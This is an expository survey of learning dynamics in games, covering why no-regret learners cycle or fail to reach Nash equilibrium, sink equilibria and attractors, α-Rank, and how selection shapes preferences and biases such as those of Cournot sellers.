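Whether an average is good enough depends on its use. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disc Game Dynamics* that someone running a simulation can average the history afterwards, but the average of a real population's history does not describe that population at any particular time. For example, a trader who trades with a population of learning algorithms on a particular day faces their current strategies, not their average.

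### Which equilibria attract learners

Because the motion preserves volume, FTRL learners cannot converge to an interior equilibrium from all nearby starting points. That would require shrinking a whole region of payoff differences to a single point. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reports that later work extended this instability, in effectively all games, to equilibria in which players randomise over only some of their actions. The argument requires separate learners. In a single population, an action's payoff depends on the same mix of actions that is changing, and the population can converge to a mixed equilibrium, as it does in the Hawk-Dove game.

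A strict equilibrium, where any player who changes alone does worse, can attract FTRL learners because the equilibrium actions' lead in cumulative payoff grows without limit as play approaches it. In the stag hunt described earlier, if each player hunts stag 90 per cent of the time, stag earns 3.7 and hare earns 3, so stag's cumulative lead grows by 0.7 per unit of time. Under exponential weights, this roughly halves the odds of hunting hare in each unit of time. As both players shift towards stag, it becomes more profitable still. Similar reasoning applies near any strict equilibrium, provided that the players start close enough that the equilibrium actions are already the best ones.

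In a potential game, a single function of the joint outcome, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. The prisoner's dilemma is an example, with a potential of 0 if both players cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do. Under the replicator equation, the expected potential rises at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs across each player's actions, added up over the players. From any starting point, it keeps rising until all the actions that a player still uses earn the same, so play cannot cycle. A high potential need not be good for the players, since in the prisoner's dilemma it is highest where their combined payoff is lowest.

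Few many-player games have a potential, but learners can reach equilibrium in many games without one. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) counted games by the players' rankings of outcomes, leaving out games with ties. In nearly every game that has a pure equilibrium, some sequence of best responses leads to it from any outcome. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially with the number of players if the number of actions stays fixed. In the other games, players are certain to reach a pure equilibrium if they follow a very simple rule, in which each player switches to a best response with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats its last action. Johnston and colleagues do not estimate how long this takes. Their count also gives every combination of rankings equal weight, and the games that people and programs actually play may be very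 unrepresentative.

### Optimistic updates and added regularisation

Some changes to the learning rule, such as optimism, can turn the outward spiral in matching pennies into an inward one. An optimistic learner uses the latest change in payoffs to predict the next payoffs. It updates on twice the latest payoff minus the one before, so if an action's payoff has just risen from 0.5 to 0.6, the learner acts as if it were 0.7. Ordinary learners spiral outwards because they respond to the opponent's previous strategy, and extrapolation corrects for this delay.

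Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, an ordinary exponential-weights update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + δ²/4. After an initial transient, an optimistic update multiplies it by about 1 − δ²/4. With δ = 0.1, optimistic updates bring play 15 per cent closer to equilibrium per loop, whereas ordinary updates move it 17 per cent further away. The extra-gradient method works similarly. It takes a trial step, then uses the payoffs there to update from the original position. Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that both methods converge to Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games.

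The penalty in FTRL smooths each player's choice, but the cumulative payoffs behind that choice can still grow for ever. Adding regularisation in the form of a continuing bonus for randomness changes what the players are trying to maximise, and play then follows the selection-mutation equation for Q-learners from the previous section. The mutation term pulls each player's odds towards even and shrinks volume, so an interior point can now attract. In matching pennies, the game's own terms still cancel in the rate of change of H, but the mutation term raises H towards 1/16, so play converges to the equilibrium.

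The same argument works in every two-player zero-sum game, but the players usually converge to a quantal response equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose the first player wins 2 from the second when both show heads, 1 when both show tails and nothing otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium, both players show heads a third of the time. At a temperature of 1, the regularised learners settle at showing heads 52 and 36 per cent of the time, and at a temperature of 0.1, 36 and 31 per cent. A lower temperature brings them closer to the Nash equilibrium, but they spiral in more slowly. In ordinary matching pennies, their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 72 per cent per loop at a temperature of 0.1, and by only 12 per cent at 0.01.

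### Why no uncoupled rule works in every game

Cross learning, Q-learning and FTRL, with or without these changes, are all uncoupled, meaning that a player's updates do not depend on the other players' payoff functions. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no uncoupled dynamics of a certain kind can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium. The theorem covers fixed, deterministic rules in continuous time under which each player's direction of movement depends smoothly on everyone's current strategy and on the player's own payoffs. It also requires that small deviations from the equilibrium die away exponentially.

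Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) clearly explain Hart and Mas-Colell's three-player example in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*. The players stand in a circle, and each wants to choose a different action from the next player. Player i earns aᵢ for choosing the first action when the next player chooses the second, 1 for the reverse, and 0 if both choose the same action. In the basic game every aᵢ is 1, and in the only equilibrium each player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

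Player 1 is willing to randomise only if player 2 chooses the first action with probability a₁/(1 + a₁). If a₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, player 2's equilibrium probability rises from 0.5 to 0.524. Player 2's payoffs have not changed, so under an uncoupled rule it cannot detect the difference.

Therefore, when the other players are at exactly one half, every position of player 2 near one half is the equilibrium of some game in which player 2 has the same payoffs as in the basic game. A rule that converges in all these games must keep player 2 still at each of these positions. Player 2 follows the same rule in the basic game, so there too it stays still after a small displacement instead of moving back to one half. The same is true of the other players.

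Stability depends on the matrix that describes how each player's speed responds to small displacements. Its diagonal entries, which describe responses to a player's own displacement, are all zero. The real parts of its eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero, so they cannot all be negative. They would all have to be negative for small deviations to die away.

Optimistic learners remember an earlier payoff, which puts them outside the theorem's assumptions. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong cite results showing that learners with some internal memory can converge locally to any given isolated, fully mixed equilibrium, though no single rule of the kind those results cover works in every game.

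### Random search and its cost

Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006) that uncoupled learning rules can guarantee convergence to a pure equilibrium, if one exists, when players experiment at random and remember only the last two rounds. Under one such rule, a player repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and its action was a best response, and otherwise chooses at random. Once the players have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they keep playing it. If they repeat any other outcome, at least one player has a better response and so chooses at random, which eventually changes the outcome and makes all the players choose at random again.

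Players need to see two rounds because a satisfied player cannot tell from one round whether the others are satisfied too. If it keeps playing the same action, the others may keep cycling, and if it keeps experimenting, it may leave an equilibrium. A change in actions between the last two rounds is a sign that the players are still searching.

The players find the equilibrium by chance, so the search takes a long time. With n players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, a random joint choice hits the equilibrium with probability 1/2ⁿ. The players have to hit it twice in a row, which takes about 4ⁿ rounds, or roughly a million for ten players.

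In the worst case, the number of rounds any uncoupled rule needs to reach even an approximate equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) proved this in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* for games with many players and two actions each, with some fixed margin of error. The result holds even when a small fraction of the players may do anything they like. Under an uncoupled rule, each player knows only its own payoffs and learns about the others' payoffs only through their actions, so Babichenko and Rubinstein calculated how much information players must exchange in this way to find an equilibrium. For two players with N actions each, they showed that the minimum number of rounds grows as a power of N.

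### Limits on any continuous dynamics

Would it help if every player knew everyone's payoffs? Milionis and colleagues showed that this does not remove every obstacle. They considered all dynamics that are deterministic, continuous and memoryless, whether time is continuous or discrete, with no requirement that the rule be uncoupled or that players try to improve their payoffs. Their example is a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced in 1986:

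| | Second player: A | Second player: B | Second player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player: A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **First player: B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **First player: C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine outcomes are equilibria. Changing one player's action at a time, one can go from (A, A) through (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B) and (C, A) back to (A, A). At each step, the player who changes is indifferent between the two actions, and the mixtures of those actions are also equilibria, so together these equilibria form a closed loop.

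The set of all strategy pairs, by contrast, is a solid region with no holes. If the loop attracted every starting point in a stable way, the dynamics would eventually squeeze this region onto a ring without tearing it. This is impossible, just as a drumskin can't be pulled onto its rim without tearing. The result also holds for approximate equilibria, with an error of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and for a range of similar games.

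The result depends on how convergence is defined. Milionis and colleagues require the equilibria to be the only points to which play can return, even with the help of arbitrarily small errors. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom also worked on the theorem, point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that weaker forms of convergence are possible in every game, because the players can pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it from wherever they are. The theorem rules out convergence in which some measure of progress falls everywhere outside the set of equilibria and is constant across each connected group of them.

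A rule that moves players straight towards an equilibrium is hardly a learning rule, because the players have to know where the equilibrium is. Computing a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. An equilibrium always exists, but no efficient algorithm for finding one is known. Biggar and colleagues proved that computing even a single step of the rule is as hard, because the step gives a line that contains the equilibrium, and they found an efficient way to search a given line for equilibria.

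They conjecture that any rule which always converges must have steps that are hard to compute, unless every problem in PPAD is easy. The difficulty of computing equilibria does not imply this, since a rule might take exponentially many steps that are each easy to compute. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, they have proved that the steps are hard to compute for two families of rules, and for rules with an easily computed measure of progress. They have also shown that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle the general conjecture.

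In some games, players choose numbers, and a player's payoff may have several peaks as its own choice varies. Learners in such games often look for a first-order Nash equilibrium, where no player can improve its payoff to first order by slightly changing its own choice. In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) constructed a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. Its first-order equilibria form a loop of six edges plus an isolated point. In this game, no continuous, deterministic learning rule can keep all these equilibria fixed and also make the whole set a stable attractor for every starting point.

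Optimistic and extra-gradient methods cannot avoid this obstacle, because the standard ways of adding memory do not remove the loop. The obstacle does not arise in an ordinary zero-sum game with mixed strategies, because the equilibria form a convex set, which cannot contain a hole. Soleymani and colleagues showed that the obstacle remains for approximate solutions even when the payoffs change slightly. Their theorem does not apply to rules that randomise, make sudden jumps, or converge to one selected solution.

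## How far rankings of outcomes predict where learning ends

The common learning rules do not reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, so we need another way to predict where they end up. One simple candidate uses only the players' rankings of the outcomes. If rankings were enough, we could predict learners' long-run behavior without measuring payoffs exactly.

### The preference graph of Shapley's game

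A preference graph shows a game's pure outcomes, with arrows between outcomes that differ in only one player's action. Each arrow points to the outcome that player prefers, and if the player is indifferent, there is an arrow each way. In the prisoner's dilemma, every path along the arrows ends at mutual defection. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but no arrow connects the two because both players' actions differ between them.

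In 1964 Lloyd Shapley used a game with three actions per player to show that fictitious play, in which each player responds optimally to the other's past actions, does not always lead to a Nash equilibrium. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, use this version of it:

| | Second player: A | Second player: B | Second player: C |
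|---|---|---|---|
| **First player: A** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **First player: B** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **First player: C** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

At (A, B) the second player earns 1 and could earn 2 by changing to C. At (A, C) the first player could then go from 1 to 2 by changing to B, and so on round a cycle of six outcomes:

(A, B) → (A, C) → (B, C) → (B, A) → (C, A) → (C, B) → (A, B)

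Each change raises one player's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers the other's from 2 to 1. In the remaining three outcomes, the players choose the same action and both get 0. Any change from these outcomes is profitable and leads into the cycle, and no profitable change leads back to them.

In the game's only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each action a third of the time and earns 1 on average. Two learners who follow the replicator equation from the same mixed strategy converge to it. But near the equilibrium, any difference between their strategies doubles about every 1.4 units of time. If the first player favours A slightly, the second moves towards C, the best reply to A. The first then moves towards B, the best reply to C. The players end up near the six-outcome cycle, where their payoffs add up to 3 instead of 2.

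Once the players are close to the cycle, they stay longer at each outcome than at the one before. For example, the stay at (A, C) ends when the first player switches from A to B. This player last switched from B to C at the start of the stay at (C, A), when the two actions had the same cumulative payoff. B then fell behind the action in use by 1 per unit of time at (C, A) and (C, B), and by 2 per unit of time at (A, B). At (A, C), B catches up by only 1 per unit of time, so this stay must last twice as long as the stay at (A, B), plus the combined length of the two stays before that. The same rule applies to every stay, so each is about 2.5 times as long as the last, and each lap of the cycle takes about 270 times as long as the previous one.

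Averaging therefore does not help here, although it does in matching pennies. At the end of each stay, the current outcome accounts for about 61 per cent of all play so far, so the averages keep cycling too.

### Sink equilibria and the conjecture

A set of outcomes is closed under profitable changes if no arrow leads out of it. A sink equilibrium is a closed set in which you can get from any outcome to any other by following the arrows. The six outcomes in Shapley's game form a sink equilibrium, as do all four outcomes in matching pennies. A strict Nash equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with a single member. Every game has at least one sink equilibrium. Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024), in *Swim till You Sink*, showed that a computer can find all of a game's sink equilibria in time roughly proportional to the size of the payoff table, but no efficient method is known for finding a Nash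 equilibrium.

In 2019 Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras suggested that the sink equilibria determine the attractors of the replicator equation, the sets that nearby trajectories approach and stay close to. Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium, so a game can have only finitely many separate attractors. They also made the rest of the idea precise in two conjectures. The weaker one is that each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and each sink equilibrium lies in an attractor. The stronger one is that the attractor is the span of the sink equilibrium, which consists of all mixed strategies that give positive probability only to outcomes in the set. In Shapley's game, the span is a loop of six edges, and along each edge one player shifts from one action to the next while the other player's action stays fixed.

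Hakim and colleagues wrote while both conjectures were still open, and assumed that sink equilibria adequately describe where play ends. They calculated the probability of play ending in each one, using a random walk in which each step is a profitable change chosen with probability proportional to its gain. Even under this assumption, rankings determined only where play could end, and the probability of each ending depended on the sizes of the payoffs.

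Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) refuted both conjectures in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, using what they call local sources. In their simplest example, two players are at an outcome inside a sink equilibrium, and either could gain by changing action alone, which would lead to another outcome in the sink equilibrium. If both change, they reach a fourth outcome outside it. Each arrow represents a change by one player, but learners adjust simultaneously, and one path of the replicator equation leads from the original outcome to a mixed equilibrium that gives the fourth outcome positive probability. Any attractor that contains the original outcome must therefore extend beyond the span.

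This disproves the stronger conjecture. Biggar and Papadimitriou also found two counterexamples to the weaker one, a three-player game and a two-player game. The two-player game has two sink equilibria but only one attractor.

### What rankings can establish

Abbadi and colleagues proved, for FTRL learners in general as well as for the replicator equation, that if a region of strategies is stable, no strictly profitable change by a single player leads from a pure outcome inside the region to one outside it. If one did, the learners could start arbitrarily close to the outcome where the change is profitable, with the other players so committed to their actions that they would hardly move for a long time. Meanwhile, the better action's lead in cumulative payoff would grow steadily until the player switched to it and left the region.

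The graph can also show that some regions are too small to be attractors. Under the replicator equation, if an attractor contains a set of outcomes that can each be reached from every other by following the arrows, it must contain the set's whole span. If every outcome in the game can be reached from every other, as in matching pennies, no region smaller than the whole strategy space can be an attractor.

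For subgames, closure is also sufficient. A subgame restricts each player to some of their actions and includes every combination of those actions. If no profitable change leads out of the subgame, every excluded action earns less than every permitted one as long as the other players stay inside. Learners who start nearby therefore abandon the excluded actions, as they do near a strict equilibrium, which is a closed subgame with one action per player.

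If a game has no ties and, from every outcome, some sequence of profitable changes leads to a pure equilibrium, then the strict equilibria are the only attractors that contain no smaller attractor. Johnston and colleagues found that almost every game with a pure equilibrium, many players and few actions per player meets this condition, so in such games rankings predict much about where learning ends.

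### A closed set that learners leave

Closure is not sufficient for sets of other shapes. Abbadi and colleagues' counterexample has three players with two actions each. Player 1 chooses front or back, player 2 left or right, and player 3 top or bottom. When player 3 chooses top, the other two play a version of matching pennies. Player 3's own payoffs are:

| Players 1 and 2 choose | Player 3 chooses top | Player 3 chooses bottom |
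|---|---|---|
| **Front, left** | 0 | 10 |
| **Front, right** | 0 | 0 |
| **Back, left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Back, right** | 1 | 0 |

No profitable change leads to the outcome back-left-bottom. The other seven outcomes form a sink equilibrium, the only closed set other than the whole game. If rankings determined stability, learners who started near the span of these seven outcomes would stay near it.

Suppose player 3 almost always chooses top, while players 1 and 2 each randomise evenly. Top earns player 3 an average of 0.5. Bottom earns 10 a quarter of the time, for an average of 2.5, so player 3 moves towards bottom. This makes back-left-bottom increasingly likely, although player 3 would do better with top whenever the other two choose back and left. Player 3 has to choose one strategy against all four combinations, and bottom's large gain in one of them outweighs its small losses in two others.

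Players 1 and 2 do not adjust in time to prevent this. Their incentives in matching pennies cancel out, much as they did in the conserved quantity H, so both players stay near even mixtures while player 3 moves away. The learners can drift a fixed distance from the span however close to it they start. They may return later, because player 2 earns more from right whenever player 3 chooses bottom, but a set is not stable if learners who start near it can first move far away.

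The instability occurs under every FTRL rule that Abbadi and colleagues consider, even when all players start by using all their actions. Biggar and Papadimitriou's analysis covered only the replicator equation. The newer example contains a local source, which is the point where player 3 chooses top and the others randomise evenly, so it leaves open Biggar and Papadimitriou's further conjecture that every unstable sink equilibrium contains a local source.

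### Adding the sizes of payoffs

Abbadi and colleagues proved that the span of a closed set is an attractor of the replicator equation if the set meets a condition that depends on the sizes of payoffs, not only on their ranking. The condition, which they call resilience to aggregate deviations, compares each outcome β inside the set with each outcome α outside it. For each pair, every player has a gain, possibly negative, from changing alone from its action in β to its action in α. The set is resilient if the sum of these gains is never positive. If the sum is strictly negative for every pair, the result extends to a wider class of FTRL rules.

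The probability of an outcome α is the product of the players' probabilities of choosing their actions in it. Under the replicator equation, its proportional growth rate is therefore the sum of those actions' payoff advantages over each player's average. Near a closed, resilient set of outcomes, the total probability of all outcomes outside the set shrinks.

In Shapley's game, the totals from (A, B) are −1 towards (A, A), −2 towards (B, B) and 0 towards (C, C). By symmetry the other five outcomes have the same totals, so the cycle passes the test. In the three-player game, for the step from front-left-top to back-left-bottom, player 1 would lose 1 by changing alone and player 3 would gain 10. The total is +9, so the test fails.

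If that payoff is reduced from 10 to 1, every arrow in the graph stays the same, but all the totals are zero or negative and the span is an attractor of the replicator equation. If the payoff is above 2, player 3 still moves away from the centre of the top face. Between 1 and 2, player 3 no longer has a reason to leave the centre, but the test does not guarantee that the span is an attractor. A set can fail the test and still be stable, as some closed subgames do.

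Abbadi and colleagues note that in preference learning or reward specification, a designer may start with an intended ordering of outcomes and then have to choose numbers to represent it. Different numbers for the same ordering can lead learners to drastically different long-run behaviour. Their simulations include four games with the same preference graph, each differing from the others in a single payoff, in which the learners approach different parts of the strategy space. A designer therefore cannot predict what several learners will do with a reward function just by checking that it puts outcomes in the right order.

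### When a cycle is stable

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) proved in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that any sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle gives an attractor of the replicator equation, whatever the sizes of the payoffs, so the arrows are enough to predict an attractor in this case. Each outcome in such a cycle has only one profitable change, so two players never want to leave it at the same time, unlike at the local source in the earlier two-player example, where both do. If the cycle has four outcomes, they form a two-by-two subgame, and learners circle inside it as in matching pennies.

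The proof for longer cycles compares the replicator equation with best-response dynamics, a continuous version of fictitious play. Under best-response dynamics, cumulative payoffs change at constant rates until a player switches action, so multiplying them by a fixed matrix gives their values one lap later. Biggar and Papadimitriou showed that in a longer cycle without outgoing arrows, the stays at outcomes grow longer from lap to lap. As the payoff differences grow, the replicator equation's laps come to nearly match those of best-response dynamics.

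The result covers James Jordan's three-player version of matching pennies, for which earlier proofs needed special assumptions about payoffs. It also implies that the cycle in Shapley's game remains an attractor when the payoffs change, as long as every arrow keeps its direction, although the change may alter how quickly the stays lengthen. Abbadi and colleagues' test applies to sets of any shape but requires knowing the sizes of the payoffs, so neither result is a special case of the other.

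### Ranking agents with α-Rank

α-Rank is a practical method based on the same graph. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, designed it to compare game-playing programs when no simple league table exists because, for example, program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They treat each program as an action in a larger game, with payoffs such as win rates from matches between the programs, and rank the programs by how much of the time an evolutionary process spends using them.

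The process has one population of m individuals for each role in the game, and at first everyone in a population uses the same program. Occasionally one individual switches at random to another program. Members of its population then copy each other, with a bias towards higher payoffs, until the newcomer has either taken over or died out. If the newcomer's payoff exceeds the incumbent's by d, its chance of taking over is

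(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd))

or 1/m if d is zero. The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. With 50 individuals and α = 0.1, a newcomer with an advantage of 1 takes over 9.6 per cent of the time, one with no advantage 2 per cent, and one with a disadvantage of 1 only 0.07 per cent. With α = 1, the better newcomer succeeds 63 per cent of the time and the worse one practically never.

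These probabilities define a random walk over the outcomes. When α is large, the walk almost always follows the arrows of the preference graph and spends nearly all its time in sink equilibria. In rock-paper-scissors, it spends a third of its time at each action. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to versions of the Go program AlphaGo and to programs for chess, simulated football and poker.

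The ranking depends on α. If α were infinite, the walk could never leave a sink equilibrium after entering it, and a game with several would have no unique ranking. If α is small, weak programs take over too often. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing. The number of outcomes also grows quickly with the number of roles, and ten programs in each of four roles give 10,000. A high rank means that a program is hard to displace, which need not be good for anyone, as when α-Rank puts defection first in the prisoner's dilemma.

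Omidshafiei and colleagues describe the graph as a very crude approximation to the replicator equation. In the three-player counterexample, facing two evenly mixed populations at once draws player 3's population towards bottom. This never happens in α-Rank, because newcomers are so rare that at most one population is mixed at any time. At large α, the method gives back-left-bottom almost no weight, while learners who all adjust together can drift towards it.

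## Theory of which preferences and biases survive selection

The learners in the previous models change their strategies but keep their objectives. Over a longer period, selection can change the objectives too. Economists traditionally expected selection to favour agents who pursue their own material payoff. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition drives out firms that fail to maximise profit, even if nobody in the surviving firms is trying to maximise it.

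This argument leaves out the effect of a firm's objective on its rivals. If competitors know that a firm cares about market share as well as profit, they may produce less, and the firm may earn more than one that cares about profit alone.

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced what economists call the indirect evolutionary approach to modelling how preferences evolve. Each player has an objective that may differ from its material payoff. The players reach an equilibrium of the game defined by their objectives, and their actions then earn them material payoffs. Objectives whose holders earn more become more common. Since selection affects objectives only through behaviour, it cannot favour one of two objectives that always lead to the same actions.

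### Two sellers and a useful mistake

Suppose two sellers bring quantities x and y of the same good to a market where the price is 1 − x − y. The first seller earns x(1 − x − y), so its best quantity is (1 − y)/2. If both sellers see the market correctly, each produces 0.333 and earns 0.111.

Now let the first seller overestimate the price by b at every quantity, and the second by c. The first seller's best quantity, as it sees things, is (1 + b − y)/2. If each knows the other's bias, they produce

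x = (1 + 2b − c)/3 and y = (1 + 2c − b)/3

The actual price is (1 − b − c)/3, so the first seller really earns

(1 + 2b − c)(1 − b − c)/9

The biased seller's profit against an unbiased rival is highest at b = 0.25. The biased seller produces 0.5, the rival cuts back to 0.25, and the biased seller earns 0.125 instead of the 0.111 it would earn without the bias. It would earn the same 0.125 if it had no bias but could commit to a quantity before the rival chose.

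But selection acts on the rival too. The best bias against a rival with bias c is (1 − c)/4, which equals c only when c is 0.2. Against a rival with that bias, a seller with any other bias earns less, so a bias of 0.2 is evolutionarily stable. Both sellers then produce 0.4, the price falls to 0.2, and each earns 0.08. Both would earn more if neither had the bias, but a seller that lost it alone would earn only 0.071, because its rival would produce more.

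A stable bias can benefit the players who have it. Suppose the sellers offer slightly different goods and set prices p and q, and the first sells 1 − p + q/2. A seller that overestimates demand now charges more, and its rival responds by charging more too. The same calculation gives a stable bias of about 0.09. Customers pay higher prices, and each seller earns 0.463, compared with 0.444 without the bias.

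The advantage depends on the rival's response, so it disappears if the bias is hidden. In the quantity game, a seller with a hidden bias of 0.2 produces 0.433 and earns 0.101 instead of 0.111, because its unbiased rival still produces 0.333. In a population where everyone has the bias, each seller produces 0.4 and earns 0.08. An unbiased newcomer produces 0.3 and earns 0.09, so selection removes the bias.

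### Why small distortions usually pay

In the quantity game, an unbiased seller already produces its best quantity, so a small change in quantity barely lowers its payoff. With a visible bias of 0.03, it produces 0.02 more, which would lower its payoff by 0.0004 if the rival did not react. But the rival produces 0.01 less, which raises the price and adds 0.0035 to the seller's payoff. As the bias shrinks, the loss shrinks with the square of the bias but the gain shrinks only in proportion to it, so a small enough bias of the right sign always raises the seller's payoff.

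Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that this reasoning holds for almost every game and almost every family of distortions. These distortions include altruism and spite, which add or subtract a share of the other player's payoff, and a concern for social status. If every degree of a distortion is present at the start, the population does not converge to players who simply maximise their material payoff. This result holds under any selection rule, such as the replicator equation, that makes objectives with a higher average material payoff grow faster.

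The theorem covers smooth games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions, know each other's objectives and play a pure equilibrium. It does not apply to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where players have only two actions and one with a slightly distorted objective still defects, so the distortion neither helps nor hurts. The exceptions allowed by "almost every" also include games in which the other player does not respond, or responds in a way that makes no difference.

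The theorem also doesn't identify which distortion survives. In games where a little altruism helps, a little spite generally harms, and vice versa. In the quantity game, spite can have the same effect as optimism, since a seller that dislikes its rival's profit also produces more. *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, a companion paper by the same three economists, studies how the distribution of preferences changes and which preferences remain in the long run.

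Yuval Heller and Eyal Winter applied similar reasoning to false beliefs about other players in their concept of biased-belief equilibrium. Each player chooses its best response to a distorted belief about the other's strategy, and each player's distortion must be a best response to the other's. A seller that always expects its rival to produce 0.2 less than it does behaves exactly like the seller that overestimates the price by 0.2, so an observer could not tell from behavior which error a seller was making. If beliefs can be wrong only by a constant amount, two sellers that each underestimate the other's output by 0.2 therefore satisfy both conditions.

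### What changes when players can see each other's objectives

The seller example allows only one kind of bias. Critics of the indirect approach, including the economist Larry Samuelson, objected that many of its results depend on a short list of possible preferences and on the assumption that players can see each other's preferences. In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya addressed both objections with a model that allows all possible preferences. A player sees its opponent's preferences with probability p, and otherwise knows only how common each set of preferences is in the population.

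They proved that if players always see each other's objectives, only efficient outcomes can be stable. In their symmetric games, an outcome is efficient if players could not earn more by all using a different strategy. If players never see each other's objectives, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. For pure-strategy outcomes, efficiency remains necessary when p, the probability that players see each other's objectives, is close to 1, and equilibrium remains necessary when p is close to 0.

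An inefficient outcome is unstable when objectives are visible. For example, a population of defectors playing the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs might be joined by a few newcomers who value mutual cooperation most, but would rather defect than be exploited. The newcomers defect against the others and earn 1, as everyone else does. When two newcomers meet, they recognise each other, cooperate and earn 3, so their average payoff is higher and they spread. Arthur Robson called this recognition a secret handshake in 1990.

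The same argument applies to the result for the two sellers. Newcomers who produce 0.4 against ordinary sellers but 0.25 against each other would earn 0.125 when paired together, compared with the usual 0.08. The bias of 0.2 is therefore stable against other biases of the same kind, but not against every possible objective.

Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma also need the right objective to remain stable. If they value mutual cooperation at 3, exploiting the other player at 2, mutual defection at 1 and being exploited at 0, they will cooperate with anyone who cooperates at least half the time. A visible newcomer that cooperates 60 per cent of the time would earn an average of 3.8 against them, more than the 3 they earn from each other, and would spread. Cooperators can prevent this if their objective makes them defect against anyone who might defect.

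When agents cannot see each other's objectives, newcomers cannot recognise each other, and a defector who enters a population of cooperators earns 5 without provoking a response. Mutual cooperation is therefore unstable, whatever the cooperators' reasons for cooperating.

### Partial visibility

Even a small chance of seeing the other player's objective can matter. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, extended the model to games in which each role has its own population, and gave a prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection is unstable at every positive p. The example game behaves the same way. Suppose newcomers cooperate when they see that they have met another newcomer, and otherwise defect. With probability p² both see it and get 3 each. With probability 2p(1 − p) only one sees it, and the two get 0 and 5. Otherwise both get 1. Their average payoff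 when they meet is

1 + 3p − p²

which is above 1 for every positive p. If they see each other's objectives one time in ten, they average 1.29, and they do no worse than the defectors when they meet defectors.

The result is surprising because mutual defection is a strict equilibrium, so anyone who cooperates against a defector loses. Newcomers avoid this loss by cooperating only when they have evidence that the other player is one of them. This evidence can be rare, but it must be reliable. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that if the signal about the other player's preferences is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable, however often players receive the signal.

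With separate populations, an outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Tu and Juang proved that every stable outcome is efficient when objectives are fully visible. With two populations, an efficient strict equilibrium is stable at every level of visibility. With three or more, newcomers in several roles can upset such an equilibrium by changing their actions together.

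These results show what can be stable but don't measure how strong selection is. Suppose a seller's unbiased rival sees the seller's bias one time in ten and otherwise assumes there is none. The best bias in the quantity game is then 0.017, and it raises the seller's average payoff by about 0.00007. With full visibility the gain was 0.014, almost 200 times as much. In a small population, chance could easily outweigh such a small advantage.

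### Can players fake their preferences?

If others treat a player better because of the objective it appears to have, a player with a different objective could imitate it. In a population of cooperators who recognise each other, an impostor who looks like a cooperator but defects earns 5, while the cooperators earn 3. Impostors spread until the signal is worthless, and the population returns to defection. This objection applies to all the results that rely on visible objectives.

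One reply is that some signals are hard to fake. The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can serve as commitments. Someone who visibly loses their temper when cheated may deter cheats, even though losing it harms them too. This works only if pretending is difficult or lowers the pretender's payoff. In the example, an impostor gains 2 from each meeting with a cooperator, so imitation is not worthwhile if it lowers the impostor's payoff by more than that. But the size of this reduction may change, because selection also favours better impostors and better ways of catching them. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* therefore models the ability to deceive as a trait that evolves along with preferences.

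Contracts can also make objectives visible. The owner of a firm can hire a manager and pay a bonus for sales, so that the manager wants to sell more than would maximise profit. Heifetz and colleagues note that their theorem implies that hiring such delegates is advantageous in almost every game. This works only if rivals believe the published contract, and the owner may be tempted to change it in private.

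Heifetz and colleagues worked out an example in which players observe each other's preferences with noise, and the population still does not converge to payoff maximisers. They did not find a general theorem, because games with imperfectly observed preferences often have many equilibria close together, and a distortion may help in one but not in another.

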